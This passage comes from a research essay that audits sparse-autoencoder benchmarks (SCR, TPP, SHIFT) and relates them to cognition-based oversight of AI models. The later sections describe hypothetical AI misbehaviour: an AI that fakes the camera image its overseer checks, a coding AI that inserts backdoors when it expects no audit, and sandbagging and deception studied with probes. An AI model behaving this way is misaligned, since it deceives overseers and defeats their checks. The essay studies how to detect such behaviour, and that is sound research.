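$$x = b + \sum_i c_i\,d_i$$

where $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, or zero if the feature is off, and $b$ is a constant vector. About 34 features are on at a time, and some are much more common than others. With more features than dimensions, the directions have to overlap slightly, as researchers believe they do in language models. About two thirds of the features form trees, in which a feature can be on only if its parent is, as "dog" implies "animal".

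Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each on these data, using five types at seven levels of L0. One measure of their true quality pairs each latent with a different feature and averages how closely the directions match:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} \lvert v_j \cdot d_i \rvert$$

Here $v_j$ is the unit-length direction of latent $j$, and the pairing is the one with the highest average. A second measure, F1, checks whether each latent is active exactly when its feature is on.

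The synthetic version of SCR uses one feature $T$ as the intended signal and another, $S$, as the spurious one. In some tasks, either signal is instead whether at least one of two features is on. $T$ and $S$ come from different trees so that each can be on without the other. The biased set contains only examples with both signals or neither, and the rest of the procedure matches the one for the biographies. There were 9 to 12 such tasks for each of three seeds.

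The table shows the rank correlation between each test's scores and the SAEs' true quality. A value of 1 means the test ranks the SAEs in exactly the right order, 0 means its ranking is unrelated to quality, and −1 means its ranking is reversed.

| Test and measure of quality | 10 latents | 100 latents | 500 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, MCC | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| SCR, F1 | +0.41 | −0.34 | −0.42 |
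| TPP on features the SAE should have learned, MCC | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP on features it has no room for, MCC | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

With 10 latents, SCR ranked the SAEs fairly well. With 50, its correlation with MCC was already −0.31, and with 500, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Sparse probing with 16 latents, which Chanin recommends over SCR, had correlations with MCC between +0.49 and +0.87 on features the SAEs should have learned.

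Part of this may be due to L0. For most types, MCC rises or levels off as L0 increases, and the correlations combine all seven levels of L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs with similar L0, and the correlations might differ at a single level.

TPP fails in another way. Its scores matched SAE quality better on less common features than on the 4,096 most common ones, which are roughly the features an SAE with 4,096 latents should learn. An SAE's scores on the rest should have little to do with its quality. In 2024, an untrained SAE had already done relatively well on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues thought this was because about 9,000 of its latents were active at once, far more than Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

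### Why a perfect dictionary can score lower

Chanin also built a perfect dictionary, whose latents are the 4,096 most common features and have exactly the right activations. The audit calls it a "perfect oracle", but it is unrelated to the oracle probe. With 10 latents ablated, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs had higher SCR scores than the perfect dictionary.

The audit doesn't give a cause, but one possibility is the cutoff problem that probably affected SHIFT on Gemma. Suppose $T$ and $S$ each add 1 to the biased probe's score. In the biased set, examples have either both signals and a score of 2, or neither and a score of 0, so training puts the cutoff at about 1. The table shows the scores after an ablation removes half or all of $S$. If a score is exactly at the cutoff, the probe is right half the time.

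| Example | Before ablation | Half of $S$ removed | All of $S$ removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ and $S$ | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| $T$ only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $S$ only | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy at detecting $T$ | 75% | 87.5% | 75% |

With an oracle at 100%, removing half of $S$ gives an SCR score of 0.5 and removing all of it gives 0, even though removing all of it leaves the better representation. Without $S$, the probe outputs 1 for every example with $T$ and 0 for every other example, so moving the cutoff to 0.5 would make it perfect. SCR leaves the cutoff at 1, so an imperfect SAE that leaves some of $S$ behind can score higher than one that removes all of it.

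This explanation is an inference from how the task works. One could test it by refitting only the probe's constant after each ablation. If the explanation is right, the perfect dictionary should then rank at or near the top. The problem may be less severe for gender than for the synthetic features. A biography usually has either male or female pronouns, so ablating latents for both raises some scores and lowers others, and these shifts partly cancel.

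Large budgets probably cause a second problem. The perfect dictionary needs only one or two latents to represent $S$. With a budget of 500, SCR also ablates about 498 others that happen to differ slightly between examples with and without $S$, and these may well include latents for $T$. A worse SAE spreads $S$ over more latents, so more of the ablated latents represent $S$. This could explain why the correlation with quality is positive at 10 latents and negative at 500.

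### Other probe settings and other synthetic data

The results also depend on the batch size used to train the probe. Chanin varied it using a single seed, and included the perfect dictionary and three deliberately damaged SAEs in the ranking. The correlation between SCR and MCC was +0.72 at a batch size of 8, +0.79 at 16 (SAEBench's default), +0.70 at 32 and +0.54 at 64. The default did best, so batch size doesn't explain the poor results elsewhere in the audit, but changing it could make the ranking less accurate.

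Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the synthetic data. With 10 latents ablated, the correlation between SCR and MCC was +0.90 when feature strengths varied more, +0.30 when features were active half as often, and −0.10 when they were active 1.5 times as often. Chanin takes this as evidence that SCR can fail on reasonable data.

These correlations are very imprecise because each comes from only five trained SAEs and one seed. With five SAEs, a rank correlation would have a standard deviation of 0.5 if the test were unrelated to quality. Sparse probing also had a correlation of 0.00 on one variant, which Chanin attributes to MCC changing irregularly with L0 in that small group. The result for the −0.10 variant is more convincing when the perfect dictionary and the damaged SAEs are included. These are easy to rank and should raise the correlation considerably, but it was still only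 +0.13.

### Failures that SCR detects and sparse probing misses

SCR gives scores near zero to SAEs with shuffled directions or random weights, as mentioned earlier. Several tests that the audit recommends didn't detect the shuffling:

| Test | Working SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
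| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Sparse probing looks only at when latents are active, so the directions don't affect it. The same is true of automated interpretability, in which one language model describes a latent and another predicts when it will be active. An SAE with shuffled directions would be useless for removing gender, yet it does as well on these tests as a working one. RAVEL, which edits one fact about a city or person and checks that others stay the same, detects the problem and is much less noisy than SCR. It is probably the best of these tests for someone who wants to edit activations, although SAEBench's version has data only for Gemma-2-2B.

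SCR can also distinguish very different SAEs. For budgets up to 20 latents, the differences in SCR between the four SAEs that Chanin followed through training were 3.5 to 3.9 times as large as the fluctuations between checkpoints. The ratio was 2.6 for RAVEL's disentangle score, 1.8 for automated interpretability and 5 to 7 for sae-probes.

The synthetic data also support the main SAEBench result. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs had the highest MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction, so the lead these SAEs have on SCR probably reflects a real advantage. However, most of the synthetic features form hierarchies, which suits Matryoshka SAEs, so the synthetic results may overstate that advantage.

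### Ranking SAEs and measuring a single edit

Chanin recommends not using SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs, and states most of the audit's limits. The training results come from one language model, with one training seed for each of the four SAEs, and the synthetic data may not resemble the features of real models. The scores on Gemma also probably measure mostly how well SAEs remove profession, so they are weaker evidence about removing gender. None of Chanin's SAEBench coauthors appears to have published a reply, but in 2024 Karvonen and colleagues had themselves advised using the two tests only as additional evidence and checking how scores change during training.

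The evidence against TPP and against SCR with 50 or more latents is strong. With 10 or 20 latents, SCR can detect large differences between SAEs but not small ones. SAEBench's main results use 20 latents, and its rankings were similar from 5 to 50 latents but did not hold at 500.

Researchers have continued to use these scores. *Aligned Training* (2026), published in the same month as the audit, uses SCR to argue for a new way of training SAEs. On Pythia-160M, the new method beat standard training at every level of L0. This is better evidence than a single comparison, because each level requires separately trained SAEs. On Gemma, standard training was slightly better when L0 was at most 110, but the difference could easily be noise. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), from November, still uses both SCR and TPP, with budgets from 2 to 100.

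*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (August 2026) treats a higher SCR score as the sign of a better SAE. Its worked example measures the baseline on biased data, where accuracy is 95%, and assumes a best possible accuracy of 75%. An edit that lowered accuracy to 55% would then score 2, twice the score for a perfect result.

Chanin's findings are about ranking SAEs and don't undermine the accuracies measured for a particular edit. When SHIFT improved the probe on Pythia-70M, the probe classified more biographies correctly, whether or not the SAEs it used had learned the model's true features.

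The perfect dictionary's low score is probably also an accurate measure of how well the biased probe worked after the ablation. Someone who couldn't retrain the probe would have been better off with one of the 11 SAEs that scored higher. But their higher scores don't show that those SAEs had learned better features, or that they would still be ahead after retraining the probe or ablating a different number of latents.

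## What do these scores say about overseeing a model through its internals?

Marks and colleagues chose the biographies as a small version of an AI safety problem. One of SHIFT's inventors described the problem in 2024 and proposed cognition-based oversight, which means judging a model by whether it produces its outputs through the intended computations, rather than by the outputs themselves.

Developers train AI systems to score well on some measure, often human approval. This training isn't enough to make models safe, because a model can score well and still behave badly in some situations. An AI guarding a diamond could let it be stolen and fake the camera picture its overseer checks. A coding AI could write secure code when it expects an audit and insert backdoors when it doesn't.

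Most oversight proposals try to get good and bad models to produce different outputs, and then help people judge which output is better, for example by having the models debate. Cognition-based oversight assumes, pessimistically, that the overseer can't tell the models apart by their outputs and has to rely on their internals. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a finite set of behavioral tests can't distinguish between hypotheses about a model that predict the same test results. Internal activations could distinguish them if the hypotheses involve systematically different computations, though the paper doesn't claim that current tools are good enough.

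### Classifiers that agree on everything one can check

A simplified version of the problem uses two classifiers, $C_1$ and $C_2$. Let $E$ be the inputs that the overseer can label. The classifiers give the same answers there,

$$C_1(x) = C_2(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in E,$$

but one of them is more accurate on the full task. The overseer has to find out which, using labels only from $E$. In the hard version, the overseer has no task inputs from outside $E$. In the relaxed version, such inputs are available but unlabeled.

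In the gender task, $E$ is the biased set of male professors and female nurses, on which a pure profession rule and a pure gender rule always agree. SHIFT addresses the hard version, though with one classifier instead of two. The researchers judged 55 of the Pythia probe's 67 influential latents irrelevant to profession, which is reason enough to distrust the probe. Given two classifiers, an overseer would prefer the one with fewer such latents.

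One objection is that SHIFT had indirect access to inputs from outside $E$, because the SAEs and the examples used to interpret them came from general text. SHIFT's inventor replied that a latent for female pronouns would be recognizable from the biased set alone. That set couldn't rule out that the latent responds to female pronouns only when they refer to nurses, but that would be a strange hypothesis. The reply is good on interpreting latents but less convincing on training SAEs, since an SAE that had seen only male professors and female nurses might never learn separate latents for gender and profession.

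Gender is also easy to recognize. Suppose instead that the intended signal is whether a statement is true, and the spurious signal is whether well-informed people believe it. People can label only statements they can judge, and on those the two signals agree. A latent for "true" and a latent for "experts think this is true" would then respond to the same examples, so a person reading the examples could not tell them apart. SHIFT's inventor expected the method to fail here because it replaces a hard question about classifiers with an equally hard one about latents.

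The diamond case is more promising. A classifier that predicts what the camera shows has to represent the camera, while one that tracks the diamond may not need to. A person could recognize latents about cameras, much as they can with latents about gender.

### The missing oracle

Computing an oracle-normalized score requires true profession labels for male nurses and female professors. The oracle probe is trained on these labels, and all three accuracies depend on them. An overseer who had the labels could use the oracle probe and wouldn't need the edit.

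The accuracies that Marks and colleagues published show that an overseer could tell little without those accuracies. This table splits each probe's accuracy, in percent, into the parts an overseer could and couldn't measure.

| Probe | Pythia, signals agree (measurable) | Pythia, signals conflict (hidden) | Gemma, signals agree (measurable) | Gemma, signals conflict (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
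| Original | 99.3 | 24.5 | 99.6 | 35.8 |
| SHIFT | 92.5 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 74.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 95.1 | 91.1 | 97.4 | 92.6 |
| Oracle probe | 92.4 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 94.4 |

The biased probe has the best measurable accuracies on both models, and the oracle probe has about the worst on Pythia. On Gemma, SHIFT without retraining would look like a failure. The overseer would have to accept lower accuracy because of what the latents seem to mean.

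Unlabeled biographies of male nurses and female professors would help a little. When an edit changes a two-way classifier's answer, exactly one of the two answers is right. If the edit changes a share $D$ of all answers, and a share $q$ of those changes are corrections, then

$$A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}} = D\,(2q - 1)$$

An overseer can measure $D$ without labels but needs them to measure $q$. On Gemma, SHIFT changed at least 30% of the answers. If it changed no more than that, about 64% of the changes were corrections, which gives the gain of 8.3 points. Without labels, the overseer would know only that accuracy had changed by between −30 and +30 points. Labeling 100 of the changed answers would let the overseer estimate the change with a standard error of about 3 points. That is little work if people can judge the answers, but they may not be able to for the diamond or for statements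 beyond human knowledge.

A high score therefore shows that a method worked on a test case where someone held back the labels, but it can't guarantee that an edit will work in deployment. For the method to work there too, the dictionary has to contain latents for the new spurious signal, and the judge has to recognize them. Experiments with cut-down SAEs by Muhamed and colleagues show how the first condition can fail. Without looking at the hidden labels, the user also has to choose the layer, the number of latents and whether to retrain.

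Finally, the test case has to be about as hard as the real one. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a paper on models that recognize when someone is testing them, says internal evidence may be the most informative kind, but only if auditors have validated the method for the property they are auditing. By that standard, success with gender doesn't validate a method for detecting deception.

### How well can a judge recognize irrelevant latents?

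Karvonen and colleagues replaced SHIFT's human judge with a language model. For each latent, they gave the model the five passages that activated the latent most, out of 10,000 samples of web text, the five output tokens it promoted most, and four worked examples. The model rated how closely the latent was related to each concept, from 0 to 4. It often gave related latents a 0, so the researchers counted any score of 1 or more as related. If the model missed a profession latent, SHIFT would ablate information that the classifier needs.

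The scores for its agreement with human labels, 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, are values of Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If half the latents were related to the concept, the judge and the human labels would agree on 72% of latents for gender and 79% for profession. The researchers adjusted the prompt after comparing the judge's ratings with 60 labels of their own. If they measured agreement on the same 60 latents, the values are probably somewhat too high, and sampling error alone could easily put the gender value off by 0.2.

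SCR scores with and without the judge's filter correlate at 0.81, which leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. The filter therefore changed the ranking of SAEs only moderately. This is weak evidence that the judge chose the right latents, because a judge that filtered out only a few latents, or chose them at random, could also leave the ranking mostly intact.

Marks and colleagues note that human labels may also differ between people and between tasks. The differences are probably small for gender pronouns, but people might disagree much more about whether a latent represents flattery or ordinary politeness.

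### Ablating concepts during fine-tuning

SHIFT trains only a probe and leaves the language model unchanged. In *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to fine-tuning, which changes the language model itself. They found SAE latents for unwanted concepts and ablated them during training so that the model would learn to do the task without them.

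They tested this on a gender task and on prompts with two multiple-choice questions, where the model had to learn to answer one and ignore the other. The training data fit more than one rule, as in the biased set. The method completely removed the gender correlation and produced the intended behavior in 10 of 16 question combinations. *Steering Fine Tuning with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025), another workshop version of the project, reports that the method succeeded in 13 of 17 cases across both tasks, much more often than ablating random latents did.

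These counts don't require an oracle, but they require test examples on which the rules disagree. They also show that the method's success on the gender task didn't guarantee success elsewhere. Between a quarter and three eighths of the question pairs failed, even though one would expect a latent to represent a question's topic.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on a task closer to practical safety. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent in users' requests. The task was difficult because the data included jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous instruction contains. The training set had 4,046 examples. A separate set of 3,850 used different sources, jailbreaks and ways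 of making harmless requests look harmful.

An ordinary linear probe did better than the SAE probes on the unfamiliar set, with an almost perfect AUROC of 0.999. The researchers had expected the opposite, since a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up spurious signals. SAE probes using one latent could not fit the training data. Those using about 20 fit it and worked on new requests of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

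The SAEs had also lost relevant information. Replacing the activations with SAE reconstructions lowered a linear probe's AUROC by 0.002 on familiar requests and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so tests on familiar data would have missed most of the drop.

This experiment has no oracle, and an oracle-normalized score would be useless anyway because a baseline of 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement. Unlike in SHIFT, nobody removed suspicious latents from the SAE probes. Smith and colleagues point out that an SAE may represent spurious signals just as well as the intended one, so a sparse probe won't necessarily rely on the intended one. They suggest that removing the spurious latents could make SAE probes more promising.

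The researchers had, in effect, already used SAEs for something similar. One latent that separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless requests included questions. They removed this difference from the data, which presumably helped the linear probe as well. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found spurious correlations about as well without SAEs, for example by looking up the texts in a general corpus to which a linear probe responded most strongly.

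### Reward models that prefer good formatting

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and training then favors the kinds of responses that score well. If the reward model favors neat formatting, the language model may learn to format its answers neatly instead of getting them right. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this preference for formatting from six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B.

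They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown formatting and one in plain text. They selected the ten latents whose activation rose most strongly and consistently with formatting, and set them to zero. They tested the change on RM-Bench, which measures how often a reward model chooses a correct response over an incorrect one. The correct response has better formatting in the Easy part, the incorrect one does in the Hard part, and both have the same formatting in the Normal part. The table gives average accuracy over the six models, in percent.

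| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
| Zeroing ten latents | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |
| Subtracting the average formatting difference | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 |

The signals agree in Easy biographies and conflict in Hard ones. Sun and colleagues use no oracle, but Normal accuracy can serve as a rough one, because formatting can't help or mislead the models there. Zeroing the latents closed $(53.5 - 46.2)/(74.2 - 46.2) = 0.26$ of the gap between Hard and Normal accuracy. The models still did 29.5 points better on Easy than on Hard, down from 41.9, so most of the preference for formatting remained.

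Sun and colleagues conclude from the last row that debiasing requires a sparse dictionary. Their comparison doesn't support this, because the simpler method subtracts the same vector $d$ from every response:

$$(h_{\text{Markdown}} - d) - (h_{\text{plain}} - d) = h_{\text{Markdown}} - h_{\text{plain}}$$

The edit doesn't change the difference between the two responses at the layer where it is applied, so any effect has to come from how later layers process the shift. LEACE would subtract more from responses with more formatting, so it would be a fairer alternative.

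The experiment also shows that an edit can fail to transfer between closely related models. When the researchers applied latents chosen on one reward model to another, Tulu, accuracy on Hard rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but accuracy on Easy fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. Average accuracy fell by 6.5 points. Someone who checked only the Hard examples would have thought the edit worked very well.

Formatting is easy to study because researchers can delete it without changing the words. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is harder to separate from good answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) trains a new reward model to separate relevant from spurious factors, and tests it on response length and sycophancy. One test adds a spurious prefix to the training data and compares each reward model with one of the same type trained on clean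 data, which serves much like an oracle. Standard reward models lost 11.4 points on familiar data and 5.8 on unfamiliar data, while the new model lost much less. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead uses SAE latents to detect and correct unreliable preferences without retraining.

### Deception probes and their oracles

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) comes closest to reporting an oracle-normalized score on a safety task. They trained deception probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception, such as hiding insider trading in a report or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They used the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most, rather than SAE latents.

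A language model read the eight examples at each end of every direction and rated, from 1 to 10, how well the contrast would carry over to other situations. No direction got more than 6. The researchers kept the 19 that got a 6 in two separate runs and trained a probe only on those. This selection used no labels from the new tasks, whereas the oracle used them to search for the directions that transferred best. The oracle's probe weights still came from the role-playing data.

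Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested probes on ten deception datasets in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained each probe to tell whether Gemma 2 9B had been told to be honest or deceptive, and varied the wording of those instructions. They report two possible references. One is the score from the best wording for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results, and the other is the score from a probe trained on the dataset itself. The second was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the last row below uses an assumed average of 0.99. All values except those in the last column are AUROCs.

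| Test and reference | Baseline | Method | Reference | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report, best directions | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.78 |
| Sandbagging, best directions | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.25 |
| Sandbagging, probe trained on sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.869 | 0.21 |
| Ten datasets, best wording for each | 0.689 | 0.721 | 0.797 | 0.30 |
| Ten datasets, probe trained on each | 0.689 | 0.721 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

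The first two rows use the same model, judge and 19 directions, yet the share of the gap closed falls from 0.78 to 0.25. A good score on one kind of deception is therefore poor evidence about another, and both kinds may differ from deception in deployment. The last two rows show that the choice of reference can change a result almost threefold.

Deception probes learn spurious signals too. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three datasets in which the truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it: a likely answer, the beliefs of the character the model is playing, or obedience to instructions. In one example, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer follows the formatting instruction.

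Each of the eight existing probes the researchers tested failed on at least one of these datasets. A new linear probe passed all three. Its training data included simple facts with answers that conflicted with instructions, so truth and obedience no longer always went together. This change in the training data did what SHIFT tries to do by ablation. The researchers could make it because they had thought of the spurious signal and knew the true answers to easy questions.

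### Dictionaries or simpler probes

For a known concept with labeled examples, the evidence favors linear probes. They take little compute, they detected harmful requests almost perfectly, and researchers can correct them by adding examples that separate the signals. After their negative results, Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it.

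They didn't recommend abandoning it, since they couldn't tell which flaws are fundamental and which are fixable. They still expect SAEs to help in investigating unexplained failures. That use is closer to the purpose of SHIFT, which is meant for spurious signals that nobody has labeled. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that even shallow descriptions based on correlations could flag worrying computations. Flagging is also less demanding than editing, because a false alarm takes some of an investigator's time but doesn't damage the model.

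Researchers can now look for unexpected concepts without SAEs. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes several methods that train a separate model to translate activations into ordinary language. One type is called an "activation oracle", which is unrelated to an oracle probe. These methods might give a judge more information than a list of example texts, but someone would still have to check the translations against cases with known answers.

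Evidence from a model's internals may also have to lead to behavioral evidence before others will act on it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that a disturbing reading of a model's internal reasoning would convince people mainly if it also predicted what the model does. Cognition-based oversight can lead to behavioral evidence. If a model that guards a diamond relies heavily on latents about one camera, the overseer can inspect that camera for tampering. Finding tampering would confirm the suspicion without an oracle.
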